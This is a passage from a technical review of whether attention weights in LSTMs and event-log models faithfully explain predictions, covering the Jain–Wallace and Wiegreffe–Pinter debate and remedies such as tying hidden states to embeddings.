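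In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) looked only at the most influential word in each sentence. Their LSTM judged whether one person or group in a sentence felt positively or negatively about another. They masked words one at a time to find the most influential one, then counted how many words someone would have to check, going down the attention ranking, before reaching it. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the LSTM relied on, so noise among unimportant words can't fully explain the low correlations.

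The high correlations for averaging models are less impressive than they look because they follow partly from the models' structure. In a model that applies attention just before the output weights, the logit is a constant plus the sum of $\alpha_t\, p_t$ over all words, where $p_t$ is the polarity score from Sun and Lu's analysis. In an averaging model, $p_t$ depends only on word $t$, so if the attention weights stay fixed, a small change in the word changes the logit by $\alpha_t$ times the change in $p_t$. The gradient score therefore contains the attention weight as a factor, and the rankings by attention and by gradient will usually agree to some extent. In an LSTM, one word can affect the hidden states at every position, so its gradient score combines many attention weights.

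Lopardo and colleagues worked out what happens when the attention weights are free to respond as well. For their classifier, which has no recurrent network, the gradient with a single attention head is

$$
\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\,\big(W_\ell v_t - f\big)\, W_k^\top q .
$$

Here $f$ is the output, $W_\ell$ contains the output weights, $v_t = W_v e_t$ is the word's vector in the attention-weighted sum, $W_k$ turns embeddings into keys, and $q$ is the query. The first term is the effect of the word with its attention fixed, the kind of gradient that Jain and Wallace used. The second term appears because changing a word also changes how much attention it gets. This term is zero if the word's value, $W_\ell v_t$, equals the output, which is the weighted average of these values for all words. Even then, a word with a large positive attention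 weight can lower the output, because the entries of $W_v^\top W_\ell^\top$ can be negative.

### Shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace next randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its words and recomputed the output from the same hidden states. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. In most datasets, the output hardly changed for many texts in which one word had originally had a large weight.

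They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for two sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the difference came close to this maximum. In the negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the output was 0.01 with either set. A reader who saw only the second set would draw a very different conclusion about which words influenced the output.

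Hospital notes that indicated diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights greatly changed their output, and the search could not find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes almost guarantee the diagnosis, so the prediction drops when the model pays them too little attention. Notes without diabetes contained no such words, and very different weights gave the same output.

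Both tests assume that it makes sense to combine a model's hidden states with weights that its attention component didn't compute. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the model, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations, in which case different sets of weights might each reveal a sufficient one.

### Weights that aren't unique can still be causes

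The two tests address different claims. One is that the weights are not unique, meaning that other weights would have given the same output. The other is that the weights do not cause the output, meaning that changing them would not change it.

Suppose three words have polarity scores of 2, 2 and −1, and there is no bias.

| Attention weights | Logit |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.85 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.85 |
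| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | −0.70 |

Moving most of the attention from the first word to the second leaves the prediction unchanged, so different weights can produce the same prediction. Moving it to the third word instead reverses the prediction, so the weights do affect the output.

In long texts, the attention weights that produce a given output are almost never unique. An average IMDB review has 179 words and therefore 179 weights, but new weights have to satisfy only two equations to keep the output the same. They must add up to 1, and their weighted sum of polarity scores must equal the old one. Many other sets of weights do this, unless nearly all the original weight is on the words with the most extreme polarity scores. Finding different weights that give the same output is therefore weak evidence that attention has no influence.

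The weights would have no effect at all only if every word had the same polarity score, because the weighted average would then be the same whatever the weights were. Shuffling is better evidence of whether the weights matter, because it doesn't select weights that happen to preserve the output. If 100 random rearrangements hardly change the prediction, the choice of weights had little influence on the prediction for that text. The hidden states and the words that produced them could still matter a great deal.

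### Setting weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention ranks hidden states by their importance to the output, leaving aside which words each state represents. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to add up to 1. For example, removing the first state changes weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training.

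The networks tested either sort questions by topic (Yahoo Answers) or predict a reviewer's rating (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp). The main network combines words into sentences and sentences into a document, with attention over the sentences at the end. Removing the sentence with the most attention changed the network's decision for about 9 percent of Yahoo questions, 14 percent of IMDB reviews, and 10 percent of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Removing a random other sentence changed it for about 2 to 5 percent. Attention was better than chance at finding a sentence that mattered, but the decision usually stayed the same without the sentence that had the most attention, even though the documents had only 4 to 16 sentences on average.

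Redundancy is one likely reason. If several sentences of a question mention sports, the network can still identify the topic after any one of them is removed. As with deleting a visit in RETAIN, removing a sentence changes the logit by its weight times the difference between its polarity score and the weighted average of the others. The attention weight scales this difference but doesn't measure its size, so removing a sentence with a weight of 0.6 and a polarity score of 2 changes the logit by only 0.06 if the others average 1.9.

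Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one at a time, in order of attention, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared attention with a random order, with an order by gradient (the slope of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight), and with an order by the product of gradient and attention. In every network that had an encoder to mix information between positions, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. The product order was often slightly better than the gradient order.

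The comparison differs somewhat for the single most important item. In 14 of their 24 networks, removing the item ranked highest by gradient changed fewer decisions than removing the one ranked highest by attention. Removing the item ranked highest by the product changed more decisions than removing attention's top item in all 24. Like Fan and colleagues' results, this supports combining a weight with its effect on the output.

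The number of removals needed to change the decision depended heavily on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words' hidden states before the decision changed. The share was smaller with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighboring words, and much smaller with no encoder. With no encoder, ranking the words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better.

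These tests assume that importance means the power to change the top class. A count of changed decisions would miss an item that made the network much less confident without changing its decision. Serrano and Smith also measured changes in all the class probabilities. The item with the most attention usually had a larger effect than a random one, but even when their weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

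### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out, but objected to how that study replaced the weights. Training adjusts the attention component together with the rest of the network, so the weights and the hidden states depend on each other. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any one trained model would produce all the new weights.

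Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unreasonable to demand a unique explanation. In their view, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They weren't surprised that other weights could give the same result, since the model combines 179 of them into one number. They proposed four tests, using the yes-or-no classification tasks from Jain and Wallace's paper.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTMs whose attention weights were all equal and compared them with LSTMs that learned their weights. If equal weights work just as well, the learned weights can hardly explain the model's success. With equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, which had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.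 F1 fell most on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706.

This test measures whether attention helps on average, so it can miss individual texts where the weights matter. A network with equal weights can also learn hidden states that make up for the missing attention, in which case the test compares two models that work differently.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models with different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary when no one tries to change them. On SST, a sentiment dataset, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. On clinical notes for patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between seeds, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there seem less remarkable. The test gives a useful baseline, but weights that stay the same across seeds could still be consistently unfaithful.

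One experiment took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights improve this network's predictions, they must carry information about which words matter for the label.

**An adversarially trained model.** They trained a second LSTM to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. For each text, the training loss was

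$$
\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),
$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions and KL the difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the weights different. Because a single model has to produce the weights for all texts, this meets their objection to Jain and Wallace's search.

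The table gives F1 for the four datasets that they kept. The last row uses weights from adversarial models with $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
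| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with attention weights it learned itself. So the LSTM tends to give more attention to words that help predict the label, rather than distributing it arbitrarily.

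Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained adversarial models whose attention weights diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.41 to 0.51. These models matched the original F1 to within 0.01 on every dataset. When the divergence was increased further, the diabetes model's F1 fell to 0.69 at a divergence of 0.65, while the IMDB model still had an F1 of 0.905 at 0.62. Models trained only to copy the predictions, with $\lambda = 0$, had an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. The usual weights thus seem to be the ones that training tends to find, although others work about as well.

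The adversarial weights were much less useful to the word-by-word network, except on the anemia notes. On IMDB, the network had an F1 of 0.700 with these weights and 0.863 with equal weights, even though the adversarial LSTM itself predicted as well as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations.

If adversarial attention weights do poorly in a simpler network that reads each word alone, that doesn't quite show they are an unfaithful explanation of the LSTM. The adversarial LSTM may have moved information from the informative words to other positions, and its attention may have picked it up there. The weights would then correctly show which hidden states the LSTM used, but they would be useless to the simpler network. The test measures whether weights fall on informative words, so a faithful explanation of a model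 that relies on something else should fail it.

The adversarial test has a similar limit in the other direction. Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, and each model's weights could be accurate about that model. An adversarial model therefore doesn't prove that the original weights were wrong, but it does show that accurate predictions don't guarantee any particular set of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should give pause to anyone who expects attention to supply the one true, faithful account of a prediction.

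### Where the dispute stands

Later experiments have mostly confirmed Jain and Wallace's measurements on LSTMs. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes a study in which Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling on sentiment analysis, question answering and other tasks, and the outputs again changed little. Tutek and Šnajder traced part of the problem to all the inputs having roughly the same influence on the prediction, which is close to the case of equal polarity scores above.

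Comparing attention with gradients has proved less reliable as a test. Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods in 2021 and concluded that researchers shouldn't judge a method by its agreement with others unless they know the right answer. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this contradicts both sides of the 2019 exchange, since Wiegreffe and Pinter had also accepted the test. In a follow-up study, Neely and colleagues found that explanation methods often don't correlate with one another. A low correlation between attention and gradients shows that at least one of them is a misleading measure of importance, but not which one.

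The answer also depends on the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) discusses work by Vashishth and colleagues suggesting that text classification may be a poor place to look for meaningful attention. Random weights hardly affect the accuracy of text classifiers, whereas equal weights make a translation model much worse. Bibal and colleagues explain that when the input is a single sequence, attention behaves more like a gate than like a choice among inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter had noticed something similar in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the weights had a larger effect on question answering over news articles. A failure to find meaningful attention in film reviews may therefore be weak evidence about translation models, but event histories, like film reviews, are single sequences.

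Bastings and Filippova question why a developer would use attention to find out which inputs mattered to a prediction. Gradient methods and deletion follow the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point along it. Computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova allow that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping people do a task faster or studying how a network works. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that developers can train attention to hide a model's reliance on an input.

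Grimsley and colleagues (2020) made a more philosophical objection, that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can intervene on it while keeping all the other variables in the network the same. This requirement seems too strict. Jain and Wallace changed the weights without changing anything that comes before them in the network, and what comes after them has to change if the weights are causes. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a better objection, that such an intervention can create combinations of weights and hidden states that the trained network would never produce.

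The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had a solid theoretical foundation. They concluded that, for their own one-layer model, gradients and LIME provide more useful information than attention weights, although they consider no method entirely satisfactory. In one of their examples, two versions of the attention explanation ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text, disagreeing with all the other methods. They also describe recent mathematical work on transformers that resembles the experiments with equal and adversarial weights. Wen and colleagues showed that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random in an accurate transformer. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer with equal attention can come close to the best possible training loss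 because its other parts compensate.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about whether attention faithfully explains a single prediction. Both accept that an LSTM's attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance and that different weights can produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest positive result is that attention tends to fall on informative words, which is useful for exploring a dataset but doesn't establish what determined the output for a particular text.

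### What carries over to composite scores

Like the attention weights, composite scores are not unique. A patient with five visits of eight codes each has 40 composite scores, which Timeline turns into 18 probabilities that add up to 1, so many other sets of scores should give nearly the same prediction. As in the text classifiers, the scores can still affect the prediction. When Bai and colleagues changed the date of the breast cancer visit, only one score changed, and the prediction switched.

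The low correlations with gradients don't carry over to composite scores, at least not for the same reason. Jain and Wallace suspected that they came from hidden states that mix many words, and the embeddings in a composite score are not mixed in this way. Even so, composite scores may not perform like the attention weights in averaging models or in Serrano and Smith's networks without an encoder, because those models pass the weighted sum more or less directly to the output weights, while the storage model and Timeline pass it through an LSTM first.

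Here too, composite scores would correlate somewhat with gradients by construction, because the score is a factor in an event's approximate contribution to the logit. A correlation of 0.6 between composite scores and this kind of gradient would therefore not be strong evidence that the scores are faithful.

Shuffling would need some adaptation, since a window with one event type has nothing to shuffle. In other windows, shuffling each row of attention weights changes each event's share of the window's total but not the total itself. The test could therefore show that attention has little influence while the decay terms have a lot. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would also apply, because the LSTM was trained on window vectors produced with the original weights.

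In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) studied a model much closer to a composite score. It applies attention directly to the inputs, adds them up and passes the sum to a separate classifier. Each input consisted of nine small pictures, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird. The other eight showed other things, such as animals, and did not affect the label. The model had to classify the relevant picture as a car, plane or bird without being given which of the nine it was.

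The model was right 95 percent of the time, but the relevant picture had the largest attention weight in only 80 percent of cases. In at least 15 percent of all cases, the model gave the right answer while putting the most weight on an irrelevant picture. When the largest weight was on the wrong picture, the model was still right at least three quarters of the time, compared with one third for a random guess, so guessing can't explain the result. The relevant picture must have influenced the output through a smaller weight. Replacing the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero raised the share of correctly placed weights to 91 percent, with accuracy almost unchanged.

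Pandey and colleagues also constructed simpler cases that used points in a plane instead of pictures. The trained models had perfect accuracy but gave the largest weight to the relevant point only about two thirds of the time. In one case, the attention component gave the relevant points of one class less weight than the irrelevant ones, and the classifier compensated by learning to recognize the resulting mixture. A composite score could mislead in the same way if the LSTM learned to recognize a type of failure from a window vector in which the relevant alarm had a low score.

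*Is Attention Explanation?* describes a related problem found when the same meaningless tokens were added to every document. Some of these tokens can attract a lot of attention because their vectors end up resembling those of informative words. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) calls such effects "combinatorial shortcuts" and reports that changes to the training procedure significantly reduced the attention on these tokens. Routine alarms that occur everywhere could attract high scores in a similar way, although none of these studies tested event logs.

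Pandey and colleagues constructed another case in which the classifier was powerful enough to find the answer in a plain average of the inputs, so the attention component never had to learn which input mattered. This case is particularly relevant to the storage model because Giurgiu and Schumann's plain LSTM did almost as well as their full model. Comparing those two models is nearly the same as Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights, except that it also removes the decay terms. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the storage data would be a poor place to look for meaningful attention. Timeline outperformed its plain LSTM, so its attention weights are somewhat more likely to matter, unless the decay terms account for the whole improvement.

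## Why does attention over hidden states not point back to single events?

Some event models, like most of the text classifiers in the previous section, apply attention to the hidden states of a recurrent network. A large weight on one state may then reflect any event the network has read up to that point.

### How an early event ends up in a late state

Applying the LSTM's cell update repeatedly, starting from an empty cell, gives the cell's content as a sum over events:

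$$
c_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big( \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r \Big) \odot i_s \odot z_s .
$$

Here $i_s \odot z_s$ is what event $s$ writes into the cell, and the product contains the later forget gates.

Suppose a device logs one serious alarm and then three routine ones, and the LSTM has a single memory cell. The serious alarm adds 0.80 to the cell and each routine alarm adds 0.02. The forget gate is 0.95 and the output gate is 0.9 at every step.

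| Event | Newly written | Cell | Share of the cell from event 1 | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (serious) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 2 (routine) | 0.02 | 0.78 | 97% | 0.59 |
| 3 (routine) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.58 |
| 4 (routine) | 0.02 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.57 |

If the attention weights on the four states are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weighted sum is 0.57. Deleting the serious alarm, which has a weight of 0.1, lowers the sum to 0.05, assuming that the gates and relevance numbers don't change. Deleting the last routine alarm, which has a weight of 0.7, and rescaling the other weights gives 0.59. The serious alarm was therefore responsible for nearly the whole output, although an engineer would conclude from the weights that the last routine alarm mattered most.

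Leaving aside the output gate and the $\tanh$, what event $s$ writes into the cell reaches the weighted sum multiplied by

$$
A_s = \sum_{t \ge s} \alpha_t \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r .
$$

This factor is 0.89 for the serious alarm and 0.70 for the last one. If all the forget gates were exactly 1, the first event would have a factor of 1 whatever the attention weights were, because every state would contain it in full. The formula understates the mixing because it treats the gates as fixed, when they depend on earlier events.

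In a bidirectional network, information can also move backwards in time. *Dipole* (Ma, Chitta and colleagues, 2017) comb
ines such a network with attention to predict diagnoses, so a large weight on a patient's first visit could reflect something that happened at the last visit.

### ATTAIN and the claim that its weights explain predictions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *ATTAIN*, moved the attention inside the LSTM. Their model predicts septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, from hospital measurements grouped by the hour. An ordinary LSTM updates its memory from the previous cell state only. ATTAIN goes back to several earlier cell states and adds them up:

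$$
C_{t-1} = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{ti}\, g(\Delta_{ti})\, c_i, \qquad
c_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t .
$$

Here $\alpha_{ti}$ is the attention weight of event $i$ at event $t$, and $g$ is a decreasing function of the time $\Delta$ between them. Zhang and colleagues took $g(\Delta) = 1/\log(e + \Delta)$ from earlier models of long health records. It falls to 0.76 at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.30 at $\Delta = 24$. Unlike Timeline's decay terms, it has no learned parameters and is the same for every kind of event.

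ATTAIN's equations don't support treating the product $\alpha_{ti}\, g(\Delta_{ti})$ as a score for event $i$, though a recent survey does so. *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs* (Das, Adams and colleagues, 2026) says that these weights show "exactly which past events and time intervals drove each prediction", but reports no experiment that tests this. It recommends ATTAIN for settings where doctors need a traceable explanation.

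The attention weights multiply cell states, and each cell state already contains information from earlier events. Zhang and colleagues computed the weights from the raw measurements at the two events because hidden states encode "the information from multiple events". (Das and colleagues wrongly describe the weights as coming from the hidden state.) Using raw measurements keeps hidden states out of the weight calculation, but the weights still multiply cell states that contain earlier events.

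A history of three events is enough to show the problem. Let the forget gate be 0.9 and ignore the time decay. At the second event, the only earlier state is the first, so its attention weight has to be 1. At the third event, let the weights be 0.1 on the first state and 0.9 on the second. What the first event wrote into the memory then reaches the third cell state along two routes:

$$
\underbrace{0.9 \times 0.1}_{\text{directly}} + \underbrace{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1}_{\text{through the second state}} = 0.09 + 0.73 = 0.82 .
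$$

The factor for the second event is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second event has nine times the weight of the first, but their factors are almost equal. The published weight covers only the direct route, and the number of indirect routes grows quickly in longer histories.

Two other gaps follow from the equations. The newest event enters through the input gate, so it has no attention weight, even though it may well determine the prediction. The second gap is in a version of ATTAIN that attends only to the last 24 events, roughly a day of hourly records. An event from 30 hours ago has no weight there but can still affect the prediction through later hidden states. Zhang and colleagues report that clinicians preferred this version.

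ATTAIN predicts well, with an AUC of 0.763 for the best version with attention alone and 0.811 for the best version with both attention and decay, compared with 0.716 for a plain LSTM. Going back to earlier memories therefore helps prediction, but that doesn't establish what each memory contains.

The evidence for ATTAIN's explanations comes from one patient, who was in septic shock at events 11 and 12. Zhang and colleagues expected a reliable model to mark event 11 as critical for event 12, and otherwise to select the same earlier events for both 11 and 12. ATTAIN did this, selecting events 4, 5 and 8 both times. This tests only plausibility, since they didn't remove any of these events to see whether the prediction changed. The weight on event 11 is also ambiguous, because ATTAIN gave events 4, 5 and 8 its largest weights when it built the memory for event 11. A weight on that memory is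 therefore partly a weight on those earlier events.

A more defensible claim is that ATTAIN's weights show how strongly the model draws on each stored memory.

### Weights that come from states but multiply inputs

Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024), in *TA-RNN*, avoided part of this problem. Their model predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will have Alzheimer's disease at the next visit. It computes attention weights from the hidden states of a recurrent network but applies them to the visits themselves, much as RETAIN does:

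$$
c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot z_j .
$$

The vector $z_j$ contains the measurements from visit $j$ plus an encoding of the time since the previous visit. Each weight therefore corresponds to a specific visit and measurement, although deleting one visit can change the weights on others.

TA-RNN's weights are harder to interpret than RETAIN's contributions for other reasons. A small neural network follows the weighted sum and sets negative values to zero partway through, so one can't divide the output exactly among the measurements. The feature weights $\beta_j$ are also always positive. TA-RNN computes them by applying a softmax to $\tanh$ outputs, which lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight within a visit can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. With 19 measurements, no weight can exceed 0.29, however much the prediction depends on that measurement. And since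 each weight multiplies the sum of a measurement and a time encoding, a high weight on a memory test is partly a weight on the visit's timing.

Al Olaimat and Bozdag assessed the explanations with heat maps. The last two of six visits had the most weight, and the top measurements were cognitive tests that other researchers had found important. A version trained without attention had F2 scores (a variant of F1 that emphasizes recall) from 0.852 to 0.905, depending on the number of visits, compared with 0.851 to 0.901 for the full model. When attention makes so little difference to performance, agreement with the medical literature is not enough support for a heat map of its weights.

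### Decay inside the cell gives no score per event

Other models account for time without producing anything that looks like a score. T-LSTM, which Baytas and colleagues published in 2017, splits the memory into a short-term and a long-term part and discounts only the former. As Das and colleagues set out its equations,

$$
c^S = \tanh(W_d\, c_{t-1} + b_d), \qquad
c^*_{t-1} = (c_{t-1} - c^S) + g(\Delta_t)\, c^S ,
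$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the time since the previous event and $c^*_{t-1}$ replaces the old memory in the LSTM's update. If the memory is 1.0, its short-term part is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.5, the new memory is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Each decay value here corresponds to a gap between two events. It applies to the whole short-term part, whichever events that part came from, so no number in the model is specific to a single event, such as the third alarm or the first diagnosis. The same is true of GRU-D, which Che and colleagues published in 2018 for medical measurements with missing values. GRU-D shrinks the hidden state as time passes and moves the last known value of a missing measurement towards that measurement's average.

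ATTAIN's weights don't reliably show how important each event is, although Zhang and colleagues criticize T-LSTM for being unable to show this. A model without event scores at least avoids the risk that people will misread such scores. Explaining a prediction by T-LSTM or GRU-D requires deleting events or using a separate attribution method.

### Hidden states that are nearly parallel

In the example with four alarms, the hidden states were all close to 0.6. Changing the attention weights from 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 moves the weighted sum only from 0.57 to 0.59. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) found that the hidden states of trained LSTMs are also similar to one another, which helps explain why shuffling attention weights often changes so little.

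They measured it with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text:

$$
\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\big(h_t, \bar h\big), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t .
$$

A conicity of 1 means all the states point the same way. The LSTMs had values between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Conicity doesn't depend on length, so attention can still matter when parallel states have very different lengths.

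Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to make the hidden states less alike. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new state the component that points along the mean of the earlier ones. If that mean points along (1, 0) and the new state is (0.9, 0.2), only (0, 0.2) remains. The diversity-trained LSTM keeps the ordinary equations but adds the conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the conicity in brackets. The last column is for an attention network that processes each word separately.

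| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity-trained | Orthogonal | Word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.1 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.3 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) | 85.4 |
| Hospital notes, anemia | 88.5 (0.46) | 90.1 (0.09) | 90.2 (0.12) | 88.3 |
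| Questions about news (CNN) | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) | 37.4 |

The modified LSTMs usually lose little accuracy, but the orthogonal LSTM loses five points on the diabetes notes and nearly nine on the news questions. On film reviews, both are about as accurate as the word-by-word network, which does not mix information across words, so someone who wants readable attention for that task could leave out the recurrence. On the diabetes notes, however, the diversity-trained LSTM keeps nearly all of its advantage over the word-by-word network.

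Attention was more faithful in the modified LSTMs by several measures. On several datasets, Mohankumar and colleagues had to erase a large share of an ordinary LSTM's states, in order of attention, before its decision changed. With the modified LSTMs, they had to erase far fewer, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. They also trained a second network to pick a small set of words that was enough for an accurate prediction. On SST, diversity training raised the share of attention on these words from 35 to 62 percent. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the share on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent, which mainly makes the explanations more plausible.

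The erasure and shuffling tests work on the hidden states, so they don't establish that each state represents its own word. If the state at each step contained only the previous event, the states could be as different from one another as the events are, with low conicity and a strong response to shuffling, yet every attention weight would point to the wrong event. The test with selected words is better evidence on this point because it compares the attention with the input.

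### Keeping each state close to its own word

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) argued that training does not require a classifier's hidden states to preserve individual words, since it rewards only the right label. They then tried several ways to make the states preserve the words.

The simplest was to append each word's embedding to its hidden state. A second method, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

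$$
\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 .
$$

Another version hides 15 percent of the words during training, and the network must predict them from their context as well as predicting the label. The table gives F1 in percent, then the points lost when the attention weights were shuffled.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Embedding appended | Tying | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
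| SST | 84.2, loses 5.0 | 83.7, loses 4.7 | 83.5, loses 18.0 | 82.8, loses 15.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3, loses 13.4 | 88.3, loses 14.0 | 87.1, loses 43.3 | 87.5, loses 26.5 |
| News topics (AG) | 95.9, loses 3.9 | 95.9, loses 2.6 | 95.0, loses 14.6 | 95.2, loses 6.6 |
| Hospital notes, anemia | 92.4, loses 22.4 | 92.8, loses 22.2 | 91.3, loses 27.6 | 89.7, loses 37.7 |

Tying lowered F1 by about one point and made the predictions depend much more on where the attention went. Appending the embedding made hardly any difference on these datasets, even though each state then contained its own word exactly. Including the word is evidently not enough, because the output weights can still rely on the part of the state that mixes in other words.

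Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the output weights on its own. In the ordinary LSTM for news topics, a single state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, so nearly any state could produce the prediction alone. Tying reduced this average to 0.62. The predictions from neutral words' states moved closer to undecided, and fewer states were enough on their own.

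The larger drop in performance after shuffling shows that the weights matter more to the output, but not that the largest weights are on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder don't claim to have made attention fully faithful, and they call for tests on texts in which people have marked the relevant words. In their preliminary experiment with stacked LSTMs, shuffling the weights in a network with three ordinary layers lowered performance by only 0.7 points on SST and not at all on 20 Newsgroups. The remedies had uneven effects in deeper networks, so a result from a single-layer model may not hold for a stacked event model.

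### A fixed score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a number that doesn't depend on context. Every word in the vocabulary has a learned score $s$, which multiplies its hidden state along with the attention weight:

$$
c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_{x_t}\, h_t .
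$$

In the simplest of the three versions, the score is the sum of the entries of the word's embedding, multiplied by one learned number. A second version, inspired by RETAIN, learns a separate number for each entry. The third passes the scaled embedding through a convolutional network first.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the explanations by deleting words from the input itself, which comes closer to showing what an engineer wants to know than erasing hidden states does. The results below are averages for LSTMs over five datasets, with the range for the three versions.

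| Measure and ranking | Without the word score | With the word score |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by deleting the top word, ranked by attention | 6.2% | 4.8–5.1% |
| The same, ranked by attention times gradient | 8.3% | 12.8–13.6% |
| Share of words to delete before the decision changes, ranked by attention | 56% | 48–52% |
| The same, ranked by attention times gradient | 44% | 16–20% |

The LSTMs' F1 never fell by more than 0.02, and on SST it rose by up to 0.05. But the attention weight alone became worse at finding the most important word. One likely reason is that each state is now multiplied by $\alpha_t s_{x_t}$, so the attention weight is only one factor. The product of attention and gradient improved because the gradient with respect to the attention weight includes the word's score and the output weights.

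Some of the improvement may come from the model and not the ranking. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that other explanation methods, including integrated gradients and leave-one-out, also usually needed fewer deletions after they added the word score. That suggests the new models depend on fewer words, so deleting words in any reasonable order changes their decisions sooner. Such models are still useful to someone who wants a short explanation, but they make it hard to tell how much more faithful attention itself became.

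None of these three studies used event logs, although all of them included hospital notes. The remedies should be easy to try on an event model, since alarms and diagnosis codes have embeddings just as words do. However, a penalty that keeps each state close to its own event discourages the LSTM from learning how the meaning of one event can depend on earlier ones, and LSTMs are useful largely because they can learn this.

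### How recent event models interpret the weights

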